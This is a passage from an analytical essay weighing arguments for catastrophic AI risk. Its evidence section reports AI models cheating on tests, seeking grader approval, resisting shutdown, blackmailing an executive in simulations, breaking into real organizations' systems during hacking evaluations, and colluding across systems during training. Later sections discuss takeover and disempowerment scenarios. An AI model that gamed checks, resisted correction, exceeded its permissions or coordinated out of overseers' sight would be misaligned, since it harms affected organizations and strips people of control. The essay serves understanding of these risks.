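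Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The same was true on another benchmark, except among Claude models, while on a third, more capable models cheated less. Task difficulty has a clearer effect, and models that behave honestly on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. This affects the strength of premise 5, because people will want to give more capable systems harder tasks.

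### What else changes when a model learns to cheat

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning. According to Rogero's summary, the models also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

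The effect resembles the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues produced by training models on insecure code. But the objection that the training was artificial is weaker here, because Anthropic studied the kind of reinforcement learning it uses for its products, where cheating can arise without anyone intending it.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduces the main result, using a simple open-source training environment and four or five runs per setting. It also finds that making the environment harder to cheat in reduces the wider misalignment, as does inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the cheating is allowed. The inoculation result agrees with Betley and colleagues' finding that training on insecure code caused no wider misalignment when the user had asked for such code. A model that cheats with permission is following instructions,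 so training strengthens obedience along with the cheating.

A third remedy was to train the model first on invented documents meant to change what it associated with cheating. Tests of its behaviour suggested that the associations had changed, but learning to cheat still made it more misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompting has gaps too.

Traits can spread in training even if nobody intends to reward them. In a harmless case in 2026, OpenAI used a reward model to give its AI a "nerdy" personality. Answers that mentioned goblins happened to score higher, OpenAI used some of those answers to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins.

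*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population. In a simple case, let p be the share of a model's attempts that show a trait, a their average score, and b the average score of the other attempts. If training strengthens each attempt in proportion to its score, one round changes p by

p(1 − p)(a − b) / (average score of all attempts)

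If 10 percent of attempts mention goblins and score 0.6 on average, while the rest score 0.5, nearly 12 percent mention goblins after one round of training and about 81 percent do after 20. The result is the same whether goblins cause the high scores or merely accompany something that does. If no attempts mention goblins, the formula gives zero, so training cannot strengthen a trait that never appears. In a toy experiment that rewarded only the quality of an action, a trait that went with quality became more common and a trait that went against it became rarer.

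Like the insecure-code experiments, this evidence supports the weaker form of the process claim and counts against the strong form, that goals and abilities develop independently.

### Pleasing the grader

A trick that works on one test may not work on others. A more serious problem would arise if models learned to seek the grader's approval in general, because they would then behave well only where they expected the grader to reward good behavior. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. Ordinary tests can't detect it, since an honest model and a reward-seeking one act alike whenever the grader rewards honesty.

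Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether OpenAI's o3 acts on what it believes the grader rewards or on what it believes the company's leadership values. They took snapshots of the model from early and late in a run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training, then fine-tuned two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise.

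| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot broke fewer promises than the early one when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty, so training had made o3's honesty depend on the grader rather than simply making o3 dishonest. Across 14 coding tests, o3 also moved towards whatever coding style it thought the grader liked, and this tendency grew during training. Little changed when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

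OpenAI gave o3 safety training between these snapshots and its release, and it is unclear how much this removed the tendency and how much it hid it. Both sets of documents also lowered the early snapshot's rate of promise-breaking well below where it started, probably because they drew attention to honesty. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The two models' training may have differed in amount or in kind. For now, the trend over the course of training is a finding about o3 and may not hold for all reinforcement learning.

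There is, however, a theoretical reason to expect reward seeking more widely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more common in reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward.

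Training on more kinds of task can favor a general strategy over narrow tricks, because the general strategy is reinforced on all of them. Suppose training has 100 rounds, split evenly among the kinds of task, and each round multiplies the odds of a successful strategy by 1.2. Each trick works on only one kind of task and starts out in 1 percent of attempts at it. Working out what the grader wants succeeds on every kind of task but starts out in one attempt in a million. With one kind of task, both strategies are reinforced for 100 rounds, and the trick stays 10,000 times as common. With two kinds, each trick gets 50 rounds while the general strategy still gets 100, and they end up about equally common. With four kinds, the general strategy ends up nearly 90 times as common as any trick.

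The example assumes that what a model learns about graders on one task carries over fully to the others, and that the general strategy scores as well as the tricks. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a more careful toy model. In that model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it is at the start. Developers train systems on many kinds of task to make them general, so if the prediction is right, the pressure toward reward-seeking comes with capability and would exist under a slow takeoff too.

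Whether a reward-seeking system would be dangerous depends on why it seeks reward. If it wants high scores for their own sake, developers might satisfy it with few resources, as Redwood Research proposed. If it pleases the grader to protect some other goal, it has no reason to continue once the grader can no longer affect it, a scenario Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Højmark and colleagues' measurement does not distinguish these cases. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how a drive to perform well in training and evaluations might lead to human disempowerment, but calls its analysis inherently speculative.

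### Shutdown and blackmail

Premise 4, that most goals make power useful, implies that a system with a task to finish has a reason to avoid being switched off. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested this by giving models a series of questions. Partway through, they notified the model that its next request would run a script that shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still answered later questions. OpenAI's o3 resisted in 7 of 100 runs even though it was instructed to allow the shutdown, and more often without that instruction.

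Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous, because the model was told to finish the questions and to allow the shutdown, but not which took priority. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tested more models with clearer instructions and reported that some still interfered, up to 97 percent of the time in certain conditions.

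*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the models are better evidence against widespread resistance than for it. It also separates three claims: that some present systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems probably will too, and that some will do so when resisting would lead to an existential catastrophe. The experiments bear directly on the first claim and give some support to the second. The third needs further argument, because a model that keeps answering questions in a test has little at stake and harms nobody.

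Ambiguous instructions are a good explanation, but they rule out only a drive to survive that overrides everything else. Instrumental convergence does not require such a drive. A model that blocks the shutdown script because it prioritizes answering its questions is an example of instrumental convergence. Telling the model that shutdown comes first changes its goal and so removes its reason to resist. The crucial question is whether developers can reliably give a system that priority, which is the problem described in premise 5.

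In its 2025 "agentic misalignment" simulations, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

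The scenario leaves the model little to do except accept its replacement or use the affair, and a system trained on fiction might continue it as a thriller. When Anthropic checked what models wrote about their situation, it found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was a test. This counts against the idea that models blackmail only when they think they are playing a part. But Anthropic did not assign those beliefs at random, and later incidents showed that what a model writes about whether a situation is real can depend on what it is already doing. Anthropic said that it knew of no such behaviour outside tests. The high rates show that models will use a threat to keep their position when a scenario pushes them hard towards it, but not how often such scenarios will arise in real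 work.

### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic added a fourth incident in a fuller assessment in September. An outside company had built the tests, which asked the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the model connected. Four Claude models attacked real systems across seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

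Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, uploading malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic treated this as the explanation in July, but said in September that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account.

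To find out what the model could have known, Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly labelled about 1 percent that way during the incident. Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. It abandoned that route only when a message stated outright that it was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of replays.

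Momentum seems to explain part of this. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when a reminder of the task's limits came last, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three more steps since the reminder.

An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, but it continued in most replays. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because the fictional target had the same name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

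Anthropic attributes the models' behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no cooperation between models and no attempt to hide what had happened. Anthropic is judging its own product, though it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The mistaken internet connection does not explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own test, where the model took a series of unauthorized actions.

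OpenAI's best-known case did involve cooperation. According to Rogero, models in training exploited an internal software system for over two months, at first to pass messages to one another and later with administrator powers. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. The company removed the models' access, repaired the faults and continued training. Within days the models had found a new way to communicate. Soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, and several other victims. They were apparently trying to cheat on the tests they were taking.

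These incidents are the clearest evidence so far about how long correction takes. OpenAI took over two months to notice the first fault, and the models got around the repair within days. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened. Both companies were testing their own models, where people should be able to watch most closely, and neither delay involved a sudden jump in capability.

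### Recklessness and the wish for power

The strongest rival explanation of the break-ins, which the evidence supports, is that the models were only trying to finish their tasks and were careless about how they did it. The incidents are still relevant to power-seeking, because Bostrom's argument is about agents that seek power as a means to other goals. Mythos 5, for example, had the task of retrieving a secret from a fictional company. To upload its package, it needed an account, which required an email address, which it believed required a phone number. It tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number, so money had become an instrumental goal.

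Once the model found a free email provider, it had no more use for the money, as Bostrom's reasoning predicts for a limited task. The incident gives little support to Thorstad's catastrophic pursuit claim, because the model took what the next step required and did not keep gathering resources in case they proved useful. But a reckless system with a larger task would need more, and nothing in these cases suggests that the models would have stopped when the harm became serious.

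The objection that tests are contrived has more force against the simulations than against the break-ins, which harmed real organizations. It still has some force against the break-ins, because a hacking exercise asks a model to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The best evidence about ordinary use is cheating on coding tasks. Rogero reports that the research group Transluce analysed real coding conversations and rated nearly 2 percent of them as severe cases of lying about success or weakening review. At that rate, a million conversations would include almost 20,000 such cases.

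In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. In the toy model of repeated repairs, this would be one round that removed over 60 percent of a known fault, far more than the 2 or 10 percent in its table. This is good evidence that people can learn from failures in weaker systems. But the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the replica, so their behaviour on the real internet could be better or worse. Anthropic's tests before release had also failed to reveal a fault this severe, so the figure is not evidence about faults that no one has found.

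The table lists the main findings with the premise that each supports and the best rival explanation.

| Finding | Premise supported | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Models cheat on tests, even when told not to | Premise 5: developers struggle to specify goals | Models misjudge what counts as cheating; some tests are badly built |
| Learning to cheat makes models worse in other ways | Premise 5, and the weaker process claim behind premise 3 | The effect may depend on how training presents the cheating, since permission reduces it |
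| Late snapshots of o3 side with the grader | Premise 5, and weakly the treacherous turn | The snapshots had no safety training, and the effect did not appear in Olmo 3 |
| Some models resist shutdown | Premise 4: most goals make power useful | Conflicting instructions |
| Models blackmail an executive to avoid replacement | Premise 4, and that models can hold harmful aims (premise 3) | A contrived story with few other options, and role-play |
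| Claude models break into real systems | Premise 5, and premise 4 on a small scale | Reckless pursuit of a task, in tests that asked for hacking |
| OpenAI's models cooperate in break-ins | Premises 4 and 5, and that systems can act together without one dominant leader | The models wanted high test scores and had no larger plan |

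## What a case built only from these premises can conclude

AI systems already cheat on tests, break into computers and sometimes resist shutdown, but people can still retrain them or switch them off. An argument that humanity will one day lose this control needs more premises than the evidence from current systems supports. None of them has to be a sudden jump in capability:

- Capability: AI will at some point far exceed human ability.
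- Agency: people will use it in the form of agents, which make plans and carry them out.
- Goals: developers will train these agents on imperfect proxies, and some agents will end up with goals that people object to.
- Power: power will help with many of those goals, and some agents will seek it.
- Correction: people will not repair the faults in time.
- Disempowerment: the agents will together gain so much power that humanity permanently loses the ability to steer its future.

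All of this could happen over thirty years, with each new system only slightly better than the last.

### Where the three theses stop

Orthogonality, instrumental convergence and Goodhart effects support only the premises about goals and power, and each of those only in part.

These premises give no reason to think that people will use AI agents. Grace gives two reasons to expect agents: goal-directed behaviour is valuable, for example to businesses, and training may produce it even if nobody intends it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, adds that people may be tempted to use even dangerous agents. He imagines very clever chimpanzees who do not care about helping people and might seize power if they saw a chance. If the chimps could design a vaccine during a pandemic, or win a senate race for whoever employed them, somebody would employ them.

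Orthogonality shows only that a very capable system could have a bad goal. Goodhart effects make faulty goals likely in practice, but many faults are no threat, such as the slightly excessive enthusiasm for green tea that Thorstad imagines.

Instrumental convergence gives good support to the claim that power will help with many goals, but much weaker support to the claim that agents will seek power regardless of the harm to other people.

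None of the three theses covers whether people will correct faulty AI systems or be disempowered by them, which depends on regulators, rival systems and how much work people hand over to AI. Someone could be certain of all three and still expect humanity to be fine, because they think companies will recall faulty systems within weeks or AI systems will keep one another in check.

### Carlsmith's six steps

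Carlsmith's report estimates the probability that each step of a similar argument happens by 2070, assuming the earlier ones have. The argument concerns AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people.

| Step | Probability | All steps so far |
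|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than systems that would not, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
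| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith asks readers to treat these numbers as tentative. His central estimate varied between about 1 and 10 percent with his mood, and the most optimistic and pessimistic inputs he tried gave totals of 0.1 and 40 percent. In May 2022, he raised the overall figure to more than 10 percent.

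Steps 1 and 2 look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. Companies already sell AI agents, and on TasteVal the best model chooses experiments more efficiently than human experts. If both steps are certain and the others keep their 2021 probabilities, the combined probability is 9.9 percent.

The steps do not require one AI system to dominate the others. Carlsmith points out that no single person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees still have no say in what happens to them. Many AI systems could likewise compete with one another and leave people with no say.

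### What takeoff speed changes

Carlsmith does not assume that takeoff will be fast, discontinuous or driven by self-improvement, though he thinks each of these could make a difference.

Takeoff speed hardly affects steps 1, 2 and 6. Whether a permanent loss of power is a catastrophe does not depend on how long the loss took. Thorstad notes that some philosophers would reject step 6 for other reasons, for example because they think our successors might be wiser and more numerous.

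Steps 3 to 5 do depend on takeoff speed. A slow takeoff gives researchers more time to learn how to build safe systems (step 3) and everyone more time to react to early failures (step 4). It probably affects step 5 most. Carlsmith writes that a trillion dollars of damage need not grow into full disempowerment, "especially in slower take-off scenarios". The first row of the table uses his numbers, and the other rows are illustrations.

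| Assumption | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total | Total if steps 1 and 2 are certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's numbers | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Slow: only step 5 changes | 40% | 65% | 20% | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| Slow: step 5 falls further | 40% | 65% | 10% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Slow: steps 3 to 5 all fall | 30% | 50% | 20% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Sudden: only step 5 changes | 40% | 65% | 80% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
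| Sudden: steps 3 to 5 all rise | 50% | 80% | 80% | 15.8% | 30.4% |

The totals for the two most extreme rows differ by a factor of about twelve, so takeoff speed matters a great deal. But a slow takeoff does not bring the risk close to zero. Even if step 5 has only a 10 percent probability, the total is about one in 80, or one in 40 if steps 1 and 2 are certain.

Carlsmith's 40 percent for step 5 is also an average over all the takeoffs he considers possible, which limits how much lower it can be for slow ones. Suppose that, given the earlier steps, he thinks a slow takeoff is three times as likely as a sudden one. If step 5 has a probability of 30 percent under a slow takeoff, it must have a probability of 70 percent under a sudden one to average 40. Learning that takeoff will be slow would lower his total from 5.1 to 3.9 percent. The probability for slow takeoffs could not be below 20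 percent, because even that requires 100 percent for sudden ones.

Someone who thinks that only a sudden jump could defeat humanity will put step 5 near zero for slow takeoffs, rather than at 40 percent. This person has to believe that people nearly always regain control, even after AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage.

That belief has some historical support. Carlsmith mentions that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build far fewer nuclear power plants, and that people have refrained from cloning humans. A frightening AI failure might lead to recalls, new laws and even worldwide bans.

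But he also gives reasons why warnings may not be enough. More capable systems may produce fewer warnings because they are better at hiding their faults. Some companies may also use systems that everybody knows are risky, which puts pressure on careful companies to do the same. His example is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. A slow takeoff would give people more time, but they may not use it well enough, as with climate change.

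### Losing control by degrees

Carlsmith's total leaves out catastrophes in which no AI seeks power. Christiano describes one in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thinks the usual picture, in which a malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly dominates everyone, is probably wrong, and he offers two alternatives.

In the gradual one, which he calls "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals that they can measure, while progress on other goals lags. Police forces want less crime, for example, but they can only measure reported crime and complaints. AI systems that optimize those numbers might catch more burglars at first, but later they might hide failures and discourage complaints because that is easier. For a while, people notice and choose better proxies. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to understand, and they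 rely on AI systems to fix it, which also optimize something measurable. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. People may never agree that anything has gone wrong, partly because many of them really are getting richer.

This scenario relies mainly on Goodhart effects and needs very little instrumental convergence, though Christiano expects the optimizing systems to end up working against attempts at reform. Its weak point is the claim that correction will fall behind. England's waiting-time targets mostly worked because patients knew whether they had had their operations. Christiano answers that AI systems could also manipulate what people believe about the results. That is plausible, but he gives no evidence of how soon or how often it would defeat such checks. He also grants that people could reasonably argue about whether the systems' purposes were much worse than those of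 company shareholders or corrupt officials. This outcome is therefore less clearly a catastrophe than extinction is.

In Christiano's other scenario, progress is gradual but the end is abrupt. Training tries a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because good work is a way to gain it. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice rewards seeming nice. At some point, people depend on so many automated systems that they could not recover if many failed at once. A war or a serious cyberattack could then start a chain of failures, in which the influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by behaving well. People might also lose control without any visible disaster, if military leaders gave an order and nobody carried it out.

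Christiano considers it very plausible that training would produce influence-seeking systems by default, though he does not know how often it would. One reassuring possibility is that training adjusts a system gradually, so it may get the goal roughly right before the system is clever enough to seek influence by doing good work.

Paul Christiano says that these problems are worse if progress is fast, but that he would still be scared if people had several years. He thinks that if takeoff were fast enough, much the same things would happen inside one laboratory. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he explains that people who have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers might not be able to reverse that decision, because they would have no other way of getting the work done and the AI workers could stop them from trying. A longer takeoff removes this problem only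 if people use the time to keep alternatives available.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2026), start from the opposite end and ask how humanity could survive. Their argument has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. They see four main ways for one of the premises to fail:

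- Technical plateau: researchers never find out how to build systems that powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: the systems' goals give them no reason to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that would.

Four possible ways of avoiding an AI catastrophe each face a difficulty. Even if superintelligence proves impossible, millions of AI systems of human ability might run much of the economy and many weapons. A ban on advanced AI has to hold everywhere, although each country gains by breaking it. Alignment could fail even if developers built a system that was indifferent to people and it flew off into space without harming anyone, because companies would then build one that stayed. Oversight relies on fallible parts, such as a human supervisor or an off switch.

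If s₁ to s₄ are the chances that each safeguard works when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)

Multiplying the four safeguards' chances of failure gives 0.01 percent if each has a 90 percent chance of working, 6.25 percent if each has a 50 percent chance, and about 66 percent if each has a 10 percent chance. Someone who trusts alignment most might give the safeguards 10, 20, 50 and 40 percent chances of working, in order, which leaves a 21.6 percent chance that all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who sees no significant risk must be unreasonably confident in some way of surviving.

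The even chances express ignorance, though, and the result depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. Four steps at 50 percent each give 6.25 percent, but six steps give 1.6 percent and two give 25 percent. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by rewriting his argument with three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 percent. The product was 4.6 percent, close to his original estimate, although he admits that he was used to thinking in six steps by then.

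Takeoff speed matters little to this argument because it covers a few thousand years. A takeoff of fifty years instead of one takes up less than 2 percent of 3,000 years. Small yearly risks add up over that time. If oversight fails with a probability of one in 1,000 each year, the chance of at least one failure in 3,000 years is about 95 percent. At one in 100,000, it is 3 percent. The long period also makes the conclusion less informative about the next fifty years. And the yearly risk need not stay constant, since people might eventually find a method of oversight that almost never fails.

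In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues respond to Rory Svarc's objection that countries have conflicting goals and seek power but do not usually destroy one another. They agree with the general point, but reply that deterrence keeps the peace between countries only if their strength is roughly comparable. People may be unable to deter AI systems that are vastly more powerful. This answer does not apply to the period before AI becomes that powerful, when an AI's willingness to fight depends on its chance of winning and on what it can gain from cooperation.

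Another critic, Leonard Dung, thinks Cappelen and colleagues overlook some ways to survive, such as well-behaved AI systems restraining the others. If so, their method gives an upper bound on the risk. Carlsmith's gives a lower bound, because he describes only one kind of catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues accept Dung's point in principle but doubt they have missed much. They also offer a reason to expect a world of many AI systems to be safer. Suppose each system has a 30 percent chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 30 percent chance of survival. If there are many, about 30 percent of them will be aligned, and peaceful bargaining might secure about 30 percent of all resources for people. Most people would prefer a certain 30 percent share to a 30 percent chance of everything. The comparison fails if the systems fight instead of bargaining, or if aligned systems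 are less capable than the rest.

### An argument that needs only one percent

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell tries to assume as little as possible. He starts from the claim that humanity will build superintelligence sooner or later. He argues that nobody can be confident this is more than a decade away, that reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1 percent chance of it happening within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long. He adds that gradual disempowerment is a credible concern even if capabilities never jump, and concludes that the risk calls for urgent research and precautions.

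This conclusion is much weaker than "catastrophe is likely", and the argument for it depends on neither takeoff speed nor Carlsmith's numbers. Chappell's 1 percent is the chance that people build the technology, so the chance that it destroys them is lower. If there is a 10 percent chance that humanity would not survive it, the risk of extinction is one in 1,000. With about 8 billion people alive, that is still 8 million expected deaths.

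One commenter replied that present AI technology cannot lead to superintelligence because it cannot recognise what it is missing and learn it efficiently. The commenter also thought safety research was neither neglected nor likely to achieve anything until the dangerous technology existed. Chappell answered that a credible chance of more than 1 percent is very different from a prediction. Further progress in 2026 has made the commenter's confidence about the technology harder to defend. The objection that safety research is unlikely to help yet is more serious, because Chappell's argument shows that a risk deserves attention but not that any particular research will reduce it.

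### Mistaken or incomplete?

If arguments that don't assume a jump in capabilities can still support serious concern, the classic argument may have been incomplete rather than wrong. In a forum discussion with Sammy Martin, who had written about the same arguments, Garfinkel suggested that the older arguments and Christiano's scenarios share an intuitive core. If people create AI systems that are more powerful than they are and have different goals, people could not stop the systems from doing things they do not want. It might also be hard to rule out subtle but extremely important differences in goals. Garfinkel did not count discontinuous progress as part of this core.

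Martin agreed with most of this, but thought that orthogonality, instrumental convergence and eventually fast progress were true and essential to any argument for AI risk. Martin thought people had mistaken a vague initial picture for the whole argument, as can happen in a young science, and that later writers were filling in the details. If Martin is right, the episode gives less reason to distrust abstract arguments about AI than it would if the original argument had been built on false assumptions.

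Garfinkel replied that he did not think orthogonality or instrumental convergence was incorrect either. He objected that many presentations had treated them as almost enough to show a high risk, when they fall far short of that. He did think the claim about speed might turn out to be false. In a well-known debate, Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected growth to become much faster but disagreed about how sudden, extreme and localized the change would be. If a sudden, extreme and localized change is unlikely, the classic argument has a mistaken premise as well as missing ones.

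The two were close to agreement by the end. The steps from "a bad goal is possible" and "power is useful" to a high probability of catastrophe were missing, and the premise that progress will be sudden may be false. Martin's claim that the theses are essential to every argument is slightly too strong, since Christiano's gradual scenario could happen with very little power-seeking. Progress that eventually becomes fast is not strictly essential either, because slow progress would only postpone the point at which AI far exceeds human ability.

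### Three conclusions of different strength

The premises about agency and goals support the conclusion that AI systems will sometimes behave in ways their developers did not want. This conclusion needs only one further premise, that developers will keep training on imperfect proxies. It does not require superhuman ability, and takeoff speed makes almost no difference to it. The cheating on coding tests has already confirmed it.

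It is also plausible that AI will cause very large harms. This would require people to give AI systems control over power grids, money, weapons or similar things, and to correct faults too slowly. Colombia's body-count rewards show that a bad target can lead to thousands of deaths when nobody outside the organization can check the results, and OpenAI took over two months to notice that its models were exploiting the company's software. Carlsmith's estimates for his first four steps imply a 14 percent chance that power-seeking causes a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The chance is 26 percent if steps 1 and 2 are certain. A slow takeoff should lower the chance, but people can correct faults too late at any speed.

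Concluding that an existential catastrophe is likely also requires a reason to think that nobody would be left with the power to correct AI systems, and a high probability at every step. For the overall probability to pass 50 percent, six equally probable steps would each need a probability of at least 89 percent. If steps 1 and 2 are certain, the other four still need to average about 84 percent, and Carlsmith gives two of them 40 percent. Making step 5 certain as well would still leave his overall probability below 25 percent.

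Greater pessimism about alignment and oversight, such as that of Yudkowsky and Soares, can lead to a much higher total probability. But this pessimism has to rest on particular claims, for example that systems will hide their faults until they can win, or that every method of oversight will fail. These claims do not follow from the three theses, and neither do the claims needed to defend a probability close to zero.

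### Does alignment still have to come first?

Bostrom wanted people to solve alignment in advance because he expected them to have only one chance. If progress is gradual, it no longer follows that they need a complete solution before they build any advanced AI, but they still need a solution in advance for any fault that a system would hide until people could no longer stop it.

The deadline may also come before any system could defeat people by force. If Christiano is right about delegation, people could lose the ability to reverse course once they depend on AI for most of their work, even if no system has yet done anything hostile.

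Waiting for a clear warning is risky because research takes time. Suppose a reliable fix for some fault takes 15 years to find, and the first convincing warning comes 10 years before people lose the ability to correct AI systems. Researchers who start at the warning will finish five years too late, even if the takeoff lasts decades. If the warning comes 30 years ahead, they can wait for it and still finish in time.

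Successful safety work can make warnings rarer, too. Christiano thinks that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see any medium-sized ones. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city. Safety technology stops it, so nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They want people to prepare to turn any accident or near miss into an effective ban, though they do not recommend allowing accidents. But by the time a large accident happens, AI may be so widespread that a ban is no longer practical.

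A solution also has to be cheap enough for companies to use. Carlsmith mentions the "alignment tax", the extra cost or lost capability of a safer system. If a safe system costs twice as much as a risky one, careful developers will lose customers to careless ones unless governments step in. Researchers can do much of the work of lowering this tax on today's systems, and they would be under far more pressure if they began after a disaster.
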